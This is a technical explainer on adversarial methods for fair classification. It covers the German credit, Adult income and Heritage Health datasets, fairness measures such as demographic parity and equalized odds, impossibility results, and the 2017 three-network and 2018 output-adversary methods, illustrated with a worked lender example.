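# Fair classification by adversarial learning on credit, income and health data

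## The prediction task, the three datasets and the measures of fairness

Fair classification is the part of machine learning concerned with automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which patients a hospital should watch, and how they can be worse for one sex, age group or race than for another. In adversarial learning, one family of methods for fair classification, the developer trains two neural networks against each other. The first predicts the outcome of interest, and the second predicts the person's sex, age or race from what the first has computed. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer predict these accurately. Many published experiments use the same three public tables of personal data, one each on credit, income and health.

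### Predicting from a table

The task is supervised classification. A table has one row per person. Most columns describe the person (occupation, weekly hours, number of prescriptions) and form the input, x. One column holds the true outcome, y, which is 1 if, say, the person repaid a loan and 0 if not. A learning algorithm uses rows with known outcomes to adjust a model so that its prediction, ŷ, matches y as often as possible. The developer then measures accuracy on rows held back from training. Many models first produce a score between 0 and 1, then use a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no.

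The protected attribute, s, is the personal trait that should not influence the prediction. Deleting its column is not enough, because other columns act as proxies for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this approach, which they call "fairness through unawareness", for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For example, a table with no sex column may still record occupation, marital status and weekly hours. Each of these is a weak clue to sex, and a model that combines a dozen weak clues may have a strong one. If the women in the training rows earned less, any combination of columns that tracks sex also helps to predict income, and the algorithm will tend to find it even if nobody intends this.

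In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) tested whether s could still be guessed after they removed it from each of the three datasets. They fitted a linear model to guess s from the remaining columns, and compared its guesses with those made from a version of the data they had processed to hide s. The guesses from the ordinary columns were clearly better every time.

Deleting s also makes it impossible to check for fairness, because every measure below compares groups defined by s. An adversary needs the true values of s in the training data to learn to predict it. The adversarial methods therefore keep the column during training, and some feed it to the network as an extra input.

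### What the adversary is

In these systems an encoder turns a person's record into a list of numbers, the representation h. A classifier takes h and outputs ŷ. The adversary is another network, which predicts s from h. Training adjusts the adversary to improve its predictions and the encoder to make them worse, so that h keeps the information the classifier needs and loses the information the adversary was using. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a game between detecting an attribute and concealing it.

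The fairness weight sets how much hiding s counts relative to accuracy. At zero, the result is an ordinary classifier. At a very high weight, the encoder may output the same list of numbers for everyone, which hides s perfectly but is useless for prediction. The interesting cases lie in between, and much of the experimental work consists of varying the weight and measuring the effect on accuracy and fairness.

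The adversarial set-up derives from the generative adversarial networks of 2014, in which one network produces imitation data and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. The adversary here is used only for training, and the developer can discard it afterwards. In machine learning, "adversarial" is better known from the study of inputs crafted to fool a trained model, such as a photograph with a few pixels altered so that a classifier mislabels it. That work has little to do with this method, which uses ordinary records and involves no outside attack on the model.

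### The three tables

| Dataset | People | What a row describes | Usual outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | A borrower at a bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 (20 attributes) | Good or bad credit rating |
| Adult | 45,222 | A respondent to a US census survey, March 1994 (14 attributes) | Annual income above $50,000 |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 in the early papers | A patient's insurance claims | Any days in hospital in the following year, or a non-zero illness index |

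Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118, more than any other dataset, and German in 35. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from the Current Population Survey, for which trained interviewers question a sample of US households, and donated it to a public repository in 1996. The full file has 48,842 people, but researchers usually report 45,222 because they drop the rows with missing entries, as *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) does.

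German is much smaller. It includes only people who had already received a loan, not rejected applicants, and its compilers included a higher share of bad credits than the bank normally had. The outcome column records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. Another column merges sex with marital status. According to Fabris and colleagues, this makes sex impossible to recover, although many papers use it as the protected attribute.

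Heritage Health comes from a prize contest built on the insurance claims of patients in a California provider network. Researchers condense the long list of claims into one row per patient, or one per patient and year. The columns listed in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) include the number of lab tests a patient had, the number of months in which they had them, the numbers of drugs and of different providers, and the number of days the insurer took to pay. These columns don't directly state the patient's age, but a reader could plausibly guess it from them.

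Models trained with no regard to fairness provide a baseline for accuracy. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports 73.7% on German, 84.4% on Adult and 86.2% on Health for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability. A more elaborate method that combines many decision trees reached 69.4% on German, the same accuracy as logistic regression on Adult, and 88.8% on Health. High accuracy on Health can mean very little. In the version that Xie and colleagues used, 85% of patients have the same outcome, so a model that always predicts that outcome is right 85% of the time.

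### Income, savings and other mismatches

Adult's outcome column is about annual income, and Zemel and colleagues describe it that way. Two years later, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) wrote in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* that it shows whether an account holder has more than 50,000 dollars in their account. Xie and colleagues call it savings, and *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (2019) repeats the word. These descriptions don't change the results, but they do affect how people interpret them. For example, Xie and colleagues illustrate their test for bias with older people who have little saved, which doesn't show what a biased model would do with income data.

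The slip may have started as a confusion with the German dataset, whose subjects Zemel and colleagues call bank account holders. The protected attributes switched between datasets at the same point. Zemel and colleagues used age for German and gender for Adult. Louizos and colleagues, using the same data splits, report gender for German and age for Adult, and the two later papers follow them.

The trait that *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* calls age in Adult may actually be sex. The paper gives the larger group's share as 67%, and men make up 67% of the table in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (31,240 of 46,443 people). A split by age could produce the same share by coincidence, so the match isn't proof. Still, it would be unwise to draw conclusions about age discrimination in particular from these Adult results.

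Of the three datasets, Health has the most varied setup. Zemel and colleagues predicted whether a patient would spend any days in hospital and split patients at age 65. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, predicted whether the Charlson index, a score of other illnesses that estimates the risk of death over the coming years, was above zero, and split patients at 70. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) also uses the Charlson index but makes gender the protected attribute. *SoFaiR* (2022) combines gender and age into a protected attribute with 18 values, and *Fairness-enhancing mixed effects deep learning improves fairness* (2023) predicts the number of days in hospital. The number of patients also varies, from about 50,000 in *FairContrast* (2025) to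 184,308 in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*.

Two papers can both report an accuracy and a fairness gap on "Health" but differ in the outcome, the protected attribute, the cut-off or the rows they use. Scores from the same paper are comparable with each other, but scores from different papers are comparable only if all four match, and often they do not.

### The measures, on one invented lender

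Suppose a lender's model decides on 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and we know who would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, which here means they would repay. The base rate is 60% in A and 30% in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 27 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 3 |
| Would not repay, approved | 8 | 14 |
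| Would not repay, refused | 32 | 56 |
| Approved in all | 62 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

Every measure in this part is calculated from the eight counts in the first four rows. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the outcome, the group and the prediction, not on how the model made the prediction.

Demographic parity holds when both groups receive the positive prediction at the same rate:

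P(ŷ = 1 | s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = B)

The vertical bar means "among those with". The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two sides, here 62% minus 41%, or 21 percentage points. Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity". Some authors divide the lower rate by the higher instead of subtracting, following a rule of thumb in US legal writing that this ratio should be at least 80%. The lender's ratio is 41/62, or 66%.

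Hardt and colleagues have two objections to this measure. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving good risks in one group and the same percentage of people at random in the other. Second, when base rates differ, even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it. In our example, the perfect lender approves 60 people in A and 30 in B. The reasons for using demographic parity come from outside the table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring or university admission, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

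Equalized odds holds when the prediction is unrelated to the group once the true outcome is fixed:

P(ŷ = 1 | s = A, y = k) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = B, y = k), for k = 1 and for k = 0

With k = 1, equalized odds compares people who would repay. The lender approves 54 of 60 in group A and 27 of 30 in group B, or 90% of each, so the false negative rate (the share of good applicants refused) is 10% in both groups. With k = 0, it compares people who would not repay. The lender approves 8 of 40 in A and 14 of 70 in B, so the false positive rate is 20% in both. Equalized odds therefore holds exactly. A perfect model also always satisfies it, which is its main attraction for Hardt and colleagues.

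Papers differ in how they measure violations of equalized odds. Madras and colleagues add the difference in false positive rates to the difference in false negative rates, so their equalized odds gap can range from 0 to 2. Other papers take the average of the two differences, or the larger one. If false positive rates differ by 10 percentage points and false negative rates by 4, the gap is 0.14 by the sum, 0.07 by the average and 0.10 by the larger difference.

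Equal opportunity keeps only one half of equalized odds. In the original definition it is the half with k = 1:

P(ŷ = 1 | s = A, y = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = B, y = 1)

In lending, equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Madras and colleagues use k = 0 instead, arguing that which outcome is favourable depends on the application. Their equal opportunity gap is therefore a difference in false positive rates, while that of Hardt and colleagues is a difference in true positive rates.

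Predictive parity turns the condition round and starts from the decision:

P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = A) = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = B)

Of the 62 people approved in group A, 54 (87%) would repay, compared with 27 of the 41 approved in group B (66%). The lender therefore fails predictive parity by 21 points, and approval is much weaker evidence of repayment for people in group B.

Calibration is the corresponding condition for scores. Writing r for the score, it holds when

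P(y = 1 | r, s = A) = P(y = 1 | r, s = B), for every value of r

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version in which both sides must also equal r, so that in each group, seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 have the positive outcome. They want this because if 0.7 means different things for A and B, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to look at the group as well. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity after a cut-off, because the people above the cut-off may have mostly high scores in one group and mostly borderline scores in the other.

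All of these measures except demographic parity assume that y is accurate. If y is a distorted record of the true outcome, error rates that are equal when measured against y may be unequal when measured against that outcome. Fabris and colleagues make this point about crime data, in which the "reoffending" column records new arrests and so depends on where the police patrol.

### Why no lender can have them all

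The lender's error rates are equal in the two groups, but its approval rates differ, and so does the share of approved applicants who repay. Two papers, written independently in 2016, show that a better model mostly can't fix this.

Chouldechova's argument is one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of approved people who repay, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then in any group

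FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This equation follows from the definitions and holds for every classifier. The first factor is the ratio of repayers to non-repayers, the second is the ratio of bad approvals to good approvals, and the third is the share of repayers who are approved. Their product is bad approvals divided by non-repayers, which is the false positive rate. For group A it is 60/40 × 8/54 × 0.9 = 0.2, and for group B it is 30/70 × 14/27 × 0.9 = 0.2.

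If the lender also gives the groups the same PPV, the last two factors are equal for A and B but the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. To raise B's PPV to A's 87% while still approving 27 of B's 30 good applicants, the lender has to cut bad approvals in B from 14 to 4, which makes B's PPV 27/31, equal to A's 54/62. A person who would not repay then has a 20% chance of a loan in group A and a 6% chance in group B, and the gap in approval rates grows from 21 percentage points to 31.

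The repaired lender satisfies both equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 90% in each group, and predictive parity, with a precision of 87% in each group. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that these two measures are compatible even when base rates differ. Predictive parity conflicts with full equalized odds, however, except in narrow cases: equal base rates, perfect prediction or, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adds, a classifier that makes no false positives.

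The equation came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Because these base rates differ so much, a score with predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

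Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores in place of yes-or-no decisions. They require calibration in their strict sense, and also that people who would repay get the same average score in both groups (call it m₁), and likewise people who would not (m₀). Calibration fixes the total score handed out in a group. Ten people with a score of 0.7 include seven repayers and receive seven points between them, so over the whole group the points add up to the number of repayers. For the two groups of applicants that means

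40 m₀ + 60 m₁ = 60 for group A

70 m₀ + 30 m₁ = 30 for group B

Doubling the second line and subtracting the first gives 100 m₀ = 0. So m₀ is 0 and m₁ is 1, which means everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. This is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would be the same equation, and many solutions would exist. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that satisfying the three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer as much as to a neural network.

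Demographic parity fits in no better. A group's approval rate is the true positive rate times p plus the false positive rate times 1 − p. If equalized odds holds, the approval gap is therefore

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates)

which for the lender is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the 21 points from before. With unequal base rates this vanishes only if the true and false positive rates coincide, meaning that the model approves good and bad applicants equally often and is useless. A lender who insists on approving 41% in both groups has to turn away at least 19 of the 60 good applicants in group A.

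A paper's claim that its results are fair is incomplete until it names the measure, and a method that improves one measure may well worsen another. Such trade-offs are normal on datasets like these, where base rates differ between groups. These trade-offs don't establish which measure is right.

### Fair predictions and leaking representations

The measures so far apply to predictions. Adversarial methods act on the representation, h, so they also need a measure of leakage, which is whether someone with access to h can guess s better than by chance or by always guessing its most common value. To test this, researchers train an attacker, a new network or simpler model, on the finished representation. Zemel and colleagues already reported the difference in positive predictions separately from the accuracy of guessing s.

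A classifier can satisfy demographic parity even when the representation it uses fully reveals the sensitive attribute. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, an estimate of creditworthiness with the same distribution for women and men, and an indicator that is 1 for women and 0 for men. A classifier that uses only the estimate has a demographic parity gap of zero, but an attacker can read everyone's sex from the indicator without error. So can a later user of the representation who wants to discriminate.

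Conversely, if h contains no information about s, every classifier that uses only h is guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity, because any gap in its predictions would give a clue to the group. In the lender's decisions, for example, guessing "A" for each approved applicant and "B" for each refused one is right for 62 people in A and 59 in B. That is 121 out of 200, compared with about 100 for a coin toss. Madras and colleagues use this observation to prove that the best possible adversary's score, under a suitable scoring rule, is an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on h.

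An attacker also makes 121 correct guesses against a lender who satisfies equalized odds exactly. When base rates differ, an accurate model with equal error rates must reveal some information about s, so an attacker's success does not show that the model violates equalized odds. For this reason, when equalized odds is the goal, Madras and colleagues give the adversary the true outcome y along with h. The adversary then gains nothing from the difference in base rates and can succeed only by finding traces of s in h among people with the same outcome.

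Leakage figures also need to be compared with the right baseline. Zemel and colleagues use 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Xie and colleagues and Madras and colleagues instead use the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, which is a better baseline when the groups differ in size. On Adult, for example, always guessing "man" gives 67% accuracy.

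## The 2017 three-network method on credit, income and health data

The method of Xie and colleagues trains an encoder, a classifier and an adversary together. Most of its parts already existed, but the work added a general formulation, an analysis of where training ends up when the protected attribute and the outcome are related, and tests on the German, Adult and Health datasets. The method became a common point of comparison. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) describes it as the method closest to its own, *Learning Invariant Representations using Inverse Contrastive Loss* (2021) tests against it, and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) cites it.

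### Earlier methods

Zemel and colleagues' method, which has no adversary, represents each person as a list of probabilities over "prototypes", which are typical records that the algorithm creates. A person gets a high probability for the prototypes they resemble. Training minimises a weighted sum of the difference between groups in the average probability of each prototype, the error in reconstructing the record, and the error in predicting y. The researchers envisaged that an impartial body would build the representation and that a vendor, such as a lender, would have to base its predictions on it.

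On Adult, the average probability of a prototype differed by at most 0.0027 between women and men. But Louizos and colleagues pointed out that matching averages isn't enough. Suppose everyone in one group has a probability of either 0 or 1 for some prototype, and everyone in the other has 0.5. The averages can be equal even though the groups are easy to tell apart. When they ran the prototype method on Adult, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) could still predict the protected attribute from the result. Their own method, the variational fair autoencoder, compresses a record into h and reconstructs it from h and s. Because s is supplied separately, h doesn't have to contain as much information about it. A further penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the whole distribution of h in the two groups.

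Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced such fixed penalties with a network that learns to predict s from h. They tested it on Adult and on about 100,000 US hospital records of diabetes patients. The hospital task was to predict readmission, and the protected attribute was race, coded as Caucasian or not. For each method they tried 100 settings on each of five random splits of the data, then picked the best model for each of a range of weights on the demographic parity gap relative to accuracy. The adversary did better on average than the prototypes at every weight on both datasets. On the hospital data, the advantage was statistically significant only when one point of parity gap counted for about two points of accuracy or less.

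They took the idea from domain adaptation, where a classifier must work on a different kind of data from the kind it was trained on, such as reviews of kitchen appliances instead of reviews of books. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained an adversary to tell the two sources apart and a representation to prevent it from doing so. Their method relies on a theorem that bounds the error on the new data by the sum of the error on the old data, a measure of how well a classifier can distinguish the two, and some further terms. Hiding the source can therefore improve accuracy on the new data, whereas hiding s in fair classification usually reduces accuracy.

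Xie and colleagues argue that an adversary is more flexible than the earlier penalties because the penalties compare two groups at a time. Eighteen age bands would require 153 pairwise comparisons, whereas an adversary only has to output 18 probabilities. This somewhat overstates the problem, since Louizos and colleagues had already suggested comparing each group with the whole population, which takes 18 comparisons. The argument is stronger for a continuous attribute such as exact age, but the 2017 experiments only use attributes with a few separate values.

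### The objective

The encoder E computes h from x and s. The classifier M, which the paper calls the "predictor", turns h into a probability for each outcome, q_M(y | h). The adversary D, or "discriminator", turns h into a probability for each group, q_D(s | h). The three networks play a game over one quantity, J, which E and M minimise and D maximises:

J = average over people of [ γ log q_D(s | h) − log q_M(y | h) ]

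The second term, −log q_M(y | h), is the classifier's loss. It is 0 if the classifier gives the true outcome a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The first term is never positive. It is near 0 when the adversary gives the person's true group a high probability, and very negative when that probability is low. The encoder affects both terms, so it lowers J by making y easy and s hard to predict from h.

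The fairness weight γ sets how much the adversary's loss counts in J relative to the classifier's loss. Suppose a change to the encoder cuts the adversary's probability for the true group from 0.9 to 0.5. With natural logarithms, this lowers J by 0.59γ. If the same change also cuts the classifier's probability for the true outcome from 0.9 to 0.5, that raises J by 0.59. The two effects cancel at γ = 1, and at γ = 2 the change lowers J overall.

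### Gradient reversal

Neural networks learn by backpropagation. After each small batch of records, the software calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient) and adjusts the parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Standard software does this for every parameter, but here the adversary and the encoder have to move the same term of the loss in opposite directions.

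Edwards and Storkey updated the adversary and the other networks on alternate batches. They found that the encoder's gradient is weak when the adversary is too good and uninformative when the adversary is too poor. It sometimes helped to pause updates to the adversary while its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause updates to the encoder while the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%.

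Xie and colleagues update all three networks at once, because earlier work on text had found this easier to optimise. They use a device from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, the gradient reversal layer, which sits between h and the adversary. One training step runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes h, and the classifier and adversary compute their probabilities from it.
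2. The software calculates two ordinary losses, L_y = −log q_M(y | h) and L_s = −log q_D(s | h).
3. It adjusts the classifier to reduce L_y and the adversary to reduce L_s.
4. It sends both gradients back towards the encoder. The reversal layer multiplies the one from the adversary by −γ.
5. It adjusts the encoder using the sum of the two.

For an encoder parameter θ and a step size μ, the last step is

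θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − γ ∂L_s/∂θ)

For example, if μ = 0.1, γ = 1, ∂L_y/∂θ = 0.2 and ∂L_s/∂θ = 0.5, then θ rises by 0.03, which increases the classifier's loss by about 0.006 and the adversary's by about 0.015. Without the reversal, θ would fall by 0.07, both losses would fall, and s would be easier to predict from h.

In the forward pass, the layer returns h unchanged, so R(h) = h. In the backward pass, it acts as if its derivative were −γ. No real function does both, and Ganin and Lempitsky describe the two equations as incompatible. The layer is a programming trick that lets ordinary minimisation software optimise two opposing objectives.

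### Why s goes into the encoder

Xie and colleagues give the encoder s, the attribute it is supposed to hide, because the same x can mean different things for different values of s. In machine translation, for example, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so an encoder that has the language can represent the word correctly. Zemel and colleagues give an example closer to fairness, in which high grades in economics might be a good predictor of success at university in one community, and excellence in sports in another. Their prototype method could also weigh the columns differently for each group.

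A simpler reason is that if men in a table work five more hours a week than women on average, the encoder needs the sex column to remove this clue by subtracting five hours from each man's figure.

This choice means that whoever uses the trained model must supply s for every new applicant. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) notes that this may be expensive or legally inadvisable, and its own method needs s only during training. Also, two applicants whose records differ only in s can get different predictions, which is what many people mean by discrimination. The 2017 paper tests the choice only in translation, where results were worse when two source languages shared an encoder, and not on the credit, income and health data.

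### Where training ends up

Xie and colleagues analyse the game assuming that the networks have unlimited capacity and enough training time. Suppose the encoder is fixed and 70% of people with a given h are women. If the adversary assigns probability q to "woman", its average score for these people is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7, the true share. The same reasoning applies to the classifier, so the optimal adversary and classifier output the true proportions p(s | h) and p(y | h).

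Entropy measures uncertainty, here in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. The conditional entropy H(s | h) is the average uncertainty about s that remains for someone who knows h. It equals the average of −log p(s | h). Putting the best adversary and classifier into J therefore leaves a problem for the encoder alone:

minimise H(y | h) − γ H(s | h)

The best encoder leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the outcome y and as much as possible about the group s. Whether it can do both depends on how s and y are related.

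If the attribute to be removed is independent of what is being predicted, a representation can lose the first and still predict the second. For example, the lighting in a photograph is unrelated to who is in it, so a representation can lose the lighting and keep the identity. The paper calls this a "win-win equilibrium", and the best solution is the same whatever the value of γ. In its test on photographs of 38 people under five kinds of lighting, accuracy in naming the person was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the variational fair autoencoder and 0.78 for logistic regression on the original images. Accuracy in guessing the lighting fell from 0.96 to 0.57, still well above the 0.20 expected from random guessing, so much of the information about lighting survived even in this easier case.

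If base rates differ, h cannot contain full information about y without also containing some about s. In this "competing equilibrium", γ sets the trade-off between preserving y and hiding s. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, call it a "win-lose equilibrium" and consider it unavoidable in fair representation learning.

### A worked case with two groups

The invented lender from the earlier example has 100 applicants in group A, 60% of whom would repay, and 100 in group B, 30% of whom would repay. For simplicity, assume that a person's record determines whether they would repay. An observer who has not seen h has 1 bit of uncertainty about an applicant's group and 0.993 bits about repayment, because 45% of all applicants would repay.

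One possible representation, the full code, is simply h = y. It leaves no uncertainty about repayment, but it gives away 0.067 bits about the group, since people who would repay are more often from A. That amount is the mutual information of s and y, I(s; y). At the other extreme, a constant code gives everyone the same h. It reveals nothing about either. The constant code has the lower J when

0.993 − γ < −0.933γ

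that is, when γ exceeds 0.993/0.067, or about 15. Below that, the objective prefers full disclosure of y to a useless representation.

An encoder can use s to produce a better code than the constant one. Suppose h takes three values. Thirty of the people in A who would repay and all 30 in B who would repay get h = 1. Forty people from each group who would not repay get h = 0. The remaining 30 people in A, who would repay, and the remaining 30 in B, who would not, get h = 2. Each value now contains equally many people from A and B, so h carries no information about the group. Repayment is uncertain only for the 60 people with h = 2, so the uncertainty averages 0.3 bits per person across both groups.

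| Code | Bits left on y | Bits left on s | J at γ = 1 | J at γ = 10 | J at γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0.933 | −0.93 | −9.33 | −18.67 |
| Constant | 0.993 | 1 | −0.01 | −9.01 | −19.01 |
| Pooled | 0.3 | 1 | −0.70 | −9.70 | −19.70 |

The pooled code beats the constant code at every γ and the full code once γ exceeds about 4.5. Codes that pool fewer people start to beat the full code at a γ of about 2.6. A lender who uses the pooled code and refuses everyone with h = 2 decides correctly for 85% of applicants, the highest accuracy possible here with equal approval rates in both groups. But the code does this by treating 30 people who would repay the same as 30 who would not, and how it treats someone depends on their group.

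At γ = 1 or below, nothing beats the full code. The uncertainty about s cannot exceed the uncertainty about s and y together, so

H(s | h) ≤ H(y | h) + H(s | y)

The full code already leaves uncertainty H(s | y) about s. Any increase beyond that therefore adds at least as much uncertainty about y, so at γ = 1 it is never a net gain. This holds for any base rates, provided the record determines the outcome. For this lender, the full code leaves a demographic parity gap of 30 points.

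### The tests on the three tables

Xie and colleagues used the same five-fold training, validation and test splits as the two older methods they compared against. The encoder and classifier each had one layer, and the adversary had three. After training, they used logistic regression as the attacker.

They set γ to 1 on all three tables and did not vary it, though they used 8 for translation and 2 for the photographs. The paper's title calls the invariance "controllable", but for tabular data the only evidence of control is theoretical. In the worked case, γ = 1 would not have closed the parity gap at all. That result does not carry over directly to real data, where the records don't fully determine the outcome, but it is a good reason to test several values. Edwards and Storkey had already tested several adversary weights on Adult. As they increased the adversary's weight relative to the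 classifier's, the parity gap fell roughly linearly and then levelled off.

The accuracies in predicting y were as follows. The last row comes from the test sets of Moyer and colleagues.

| Method | German | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Zemel and colleagues | 0.723 | 0.823 |
| Louizos and colleagues | 0.727 | 0.813 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.744 | 0.844 |
| Always the more common outcome | 0.695 | 0.752 |

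The lead on German is weak evidence of a real difference. It is 0.017, or 17 people in 1,000, and sampling error alone is about 14 people in 1,000 even if every person in the table served once as a test case. Adult is about 45 times larger, so chance is unlikely to explain a lead of two or three points there.

Differences in how carefully each method was tuned are a better explanation. When Moyer and colleagues reran the methods, following the published design as closely as they could, the three-network method reached 0.831 on Adult and the variational fair autoencoder 0.842. On German the three-network method scored 0.695, no better than always guessing the more common outcome, while the autoencoder scored 0.720. The rerun used sex as the protected attribute for Adult and age for German, as in the original prototype experiments, so it is not an exact repetition. Jaiswal and colleagues list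 0.83 and 0.70 for the three-network method. These are the same figures rounded, and both teams worked at the same institute, so they may not come from a separate run. Their figures for the autoencoder are 0.76 on Adult and 0.70 on German, which again puts the three-network method ahead on Adult, so the ranking seems to depend on who runs the comparison.

On Health, every method was barely more accurate than always guessing the majority outcome, which is right 85% of the time. Xie and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may be the cause. Louizos and colleagues had the same problem two years earlier, when each of their classifiers seemed to predict the common outcome for every patient. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has no parity gap, so this version of Health can't be used to test whether a method keeps useful information while hiding age.

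The logistic regression could not predict s from the representations produced by any of the three fair methods. Its accuracy was close to the share of the larger group. This is a weak test, because logistic regression can only find simple patterns. Moyer and colleagues easily recovered s with newly trained networks, and *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) suggests that adversarial training may only hide s without removing it.

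Accuracy is also an insensitive measure when one group is much larger. In the version of the German dataset that Jaiswal and colleagues used, 80% of people have the same sex. A representation could split people into two equal halves, one 65% men and the other 95% men. The representation would contain information about sex, but the most accurate guess in both halves would be "man", which is right 80% of the time. An attacker without the representation could do equally well by always guessing "man".

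### Accuracy on "biased categories"

Xie and colleagues also define their own fairness score. For each value of y, they call the smaller group among people with that outcome the "biased category", and they average the model's accuracy across these categories. Their reasoning is that a biased model should make more mistakes on people who do not fit the usual pattern for their group.

For the invented lender, B is the smaller group among people who would repay, and A is the smaller group among those who would not. The lender approves 27 of the 30 people in B who would repay (90%) and refuses 32 of the 40 people in A who would not (80%), so its score is the average of the two rates, 85%.

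On Adult, the three-network method scored 0.788, compared with 0.748 for a model with no fairness constraint. On German, it scored 0.676, compared with 0.648. Its overall accuracy was similar to the unconstrained model's or lower, so the improvement on these categories does not come simply from a better model. This improvement is the paper's best evidence that the adversary changed the predictions usefully.

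However, the score covers only some of the people and doesn't compare the groups. A lender who approved everyone in B and refused everyone in A would be right about every good risk in B and every bad risk in A, so the score would be 100% despite a demographic parity gap of 100 points.

On Adult the score works differently because one group is so much larger. The larger group makes up about 67% of the table and only about 25% of people have high incomes, so the smaller group must be a minority of low earners. If the attribute is sex, as Moyer and colleagues say in a footnote about papers that report it as age, the smaller group is women, who are also a minority of high earners. The score is then the average of the model's accuracy on high-earning women and its accuracy on low-earning women, and it leaves out men. A rise from 0.748 to 0.788 would mean higher average accuracy for women, most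 likely because the model recognised more of the high earners among them. It would not show whether the error rates of women and men had moved closer together.

Xie and colleagues do not report a demographic parity gap, although all three earlier fairness papers did, or an equalized odds gap, which Hardt and colleagues had defined the year before. Their logistic regression that predicts s cannot replace these measures, because predictions can differ between groups even when a classifier cannot recover s from the representation. When Louizos and colleagues ran the prototype method on the German data, their classifiers could not recover the protected attribute from the representation, but the predictions had a larger parity gap than the autoencoder's.

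## An adversary that sees only the prediction: the 2018 income test

Xie and colleagues' adversary takes the representation h as input. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave theirs only the classifier's output, in some cases together with the true outcome. This ties the adversary directly to the fairness measure the developer wants to satisfy. The method works with any classifier trained by gradient descent, even logistic regression, which has no separate representation. A deeper classifier may still encode s in its inner layers, which matters if someone reuses h.

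In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) had already used an output-level adversary to make a classifier for particle physics insensitive to uncertain experimental conditions. They also described a version restricted to one true outcome, and a weight λ that trades accuracy against independence. *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018) applies the same design to predictions of reoffending, with race as the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues added a way to target equalized odds and a new update rule. They ran tests on word analogies and on Adult, and for Adult they gave all the counts needed to check the result.

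### How the adversary's inputs select the measure

| Fairness measure | What the adversary receives | Whom it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | ŷ | Everyone |
| Equalized odds | ŷ and y | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | ŷ | Only people with the chosen true outcome |

Here ŷ is the classifier's score, not its yes-or-no decision, because a hard cut-off would pass no useful gradient back to the classifier.

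The invented lender, whose error rates are equal in both groups, shows why giving the adversary y changes the target. The lender's decisions alone are a clue to an applicant's group. They add nothing once the adversary also has y, which records whether the applicant would repay. Group A makes up two-thirds of both the approved repayers (54 of 81) and the refused ones (6 of 9). Among people who would not repay, A makes up 36% of both the approved and the refused.

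### The update rule and the projection

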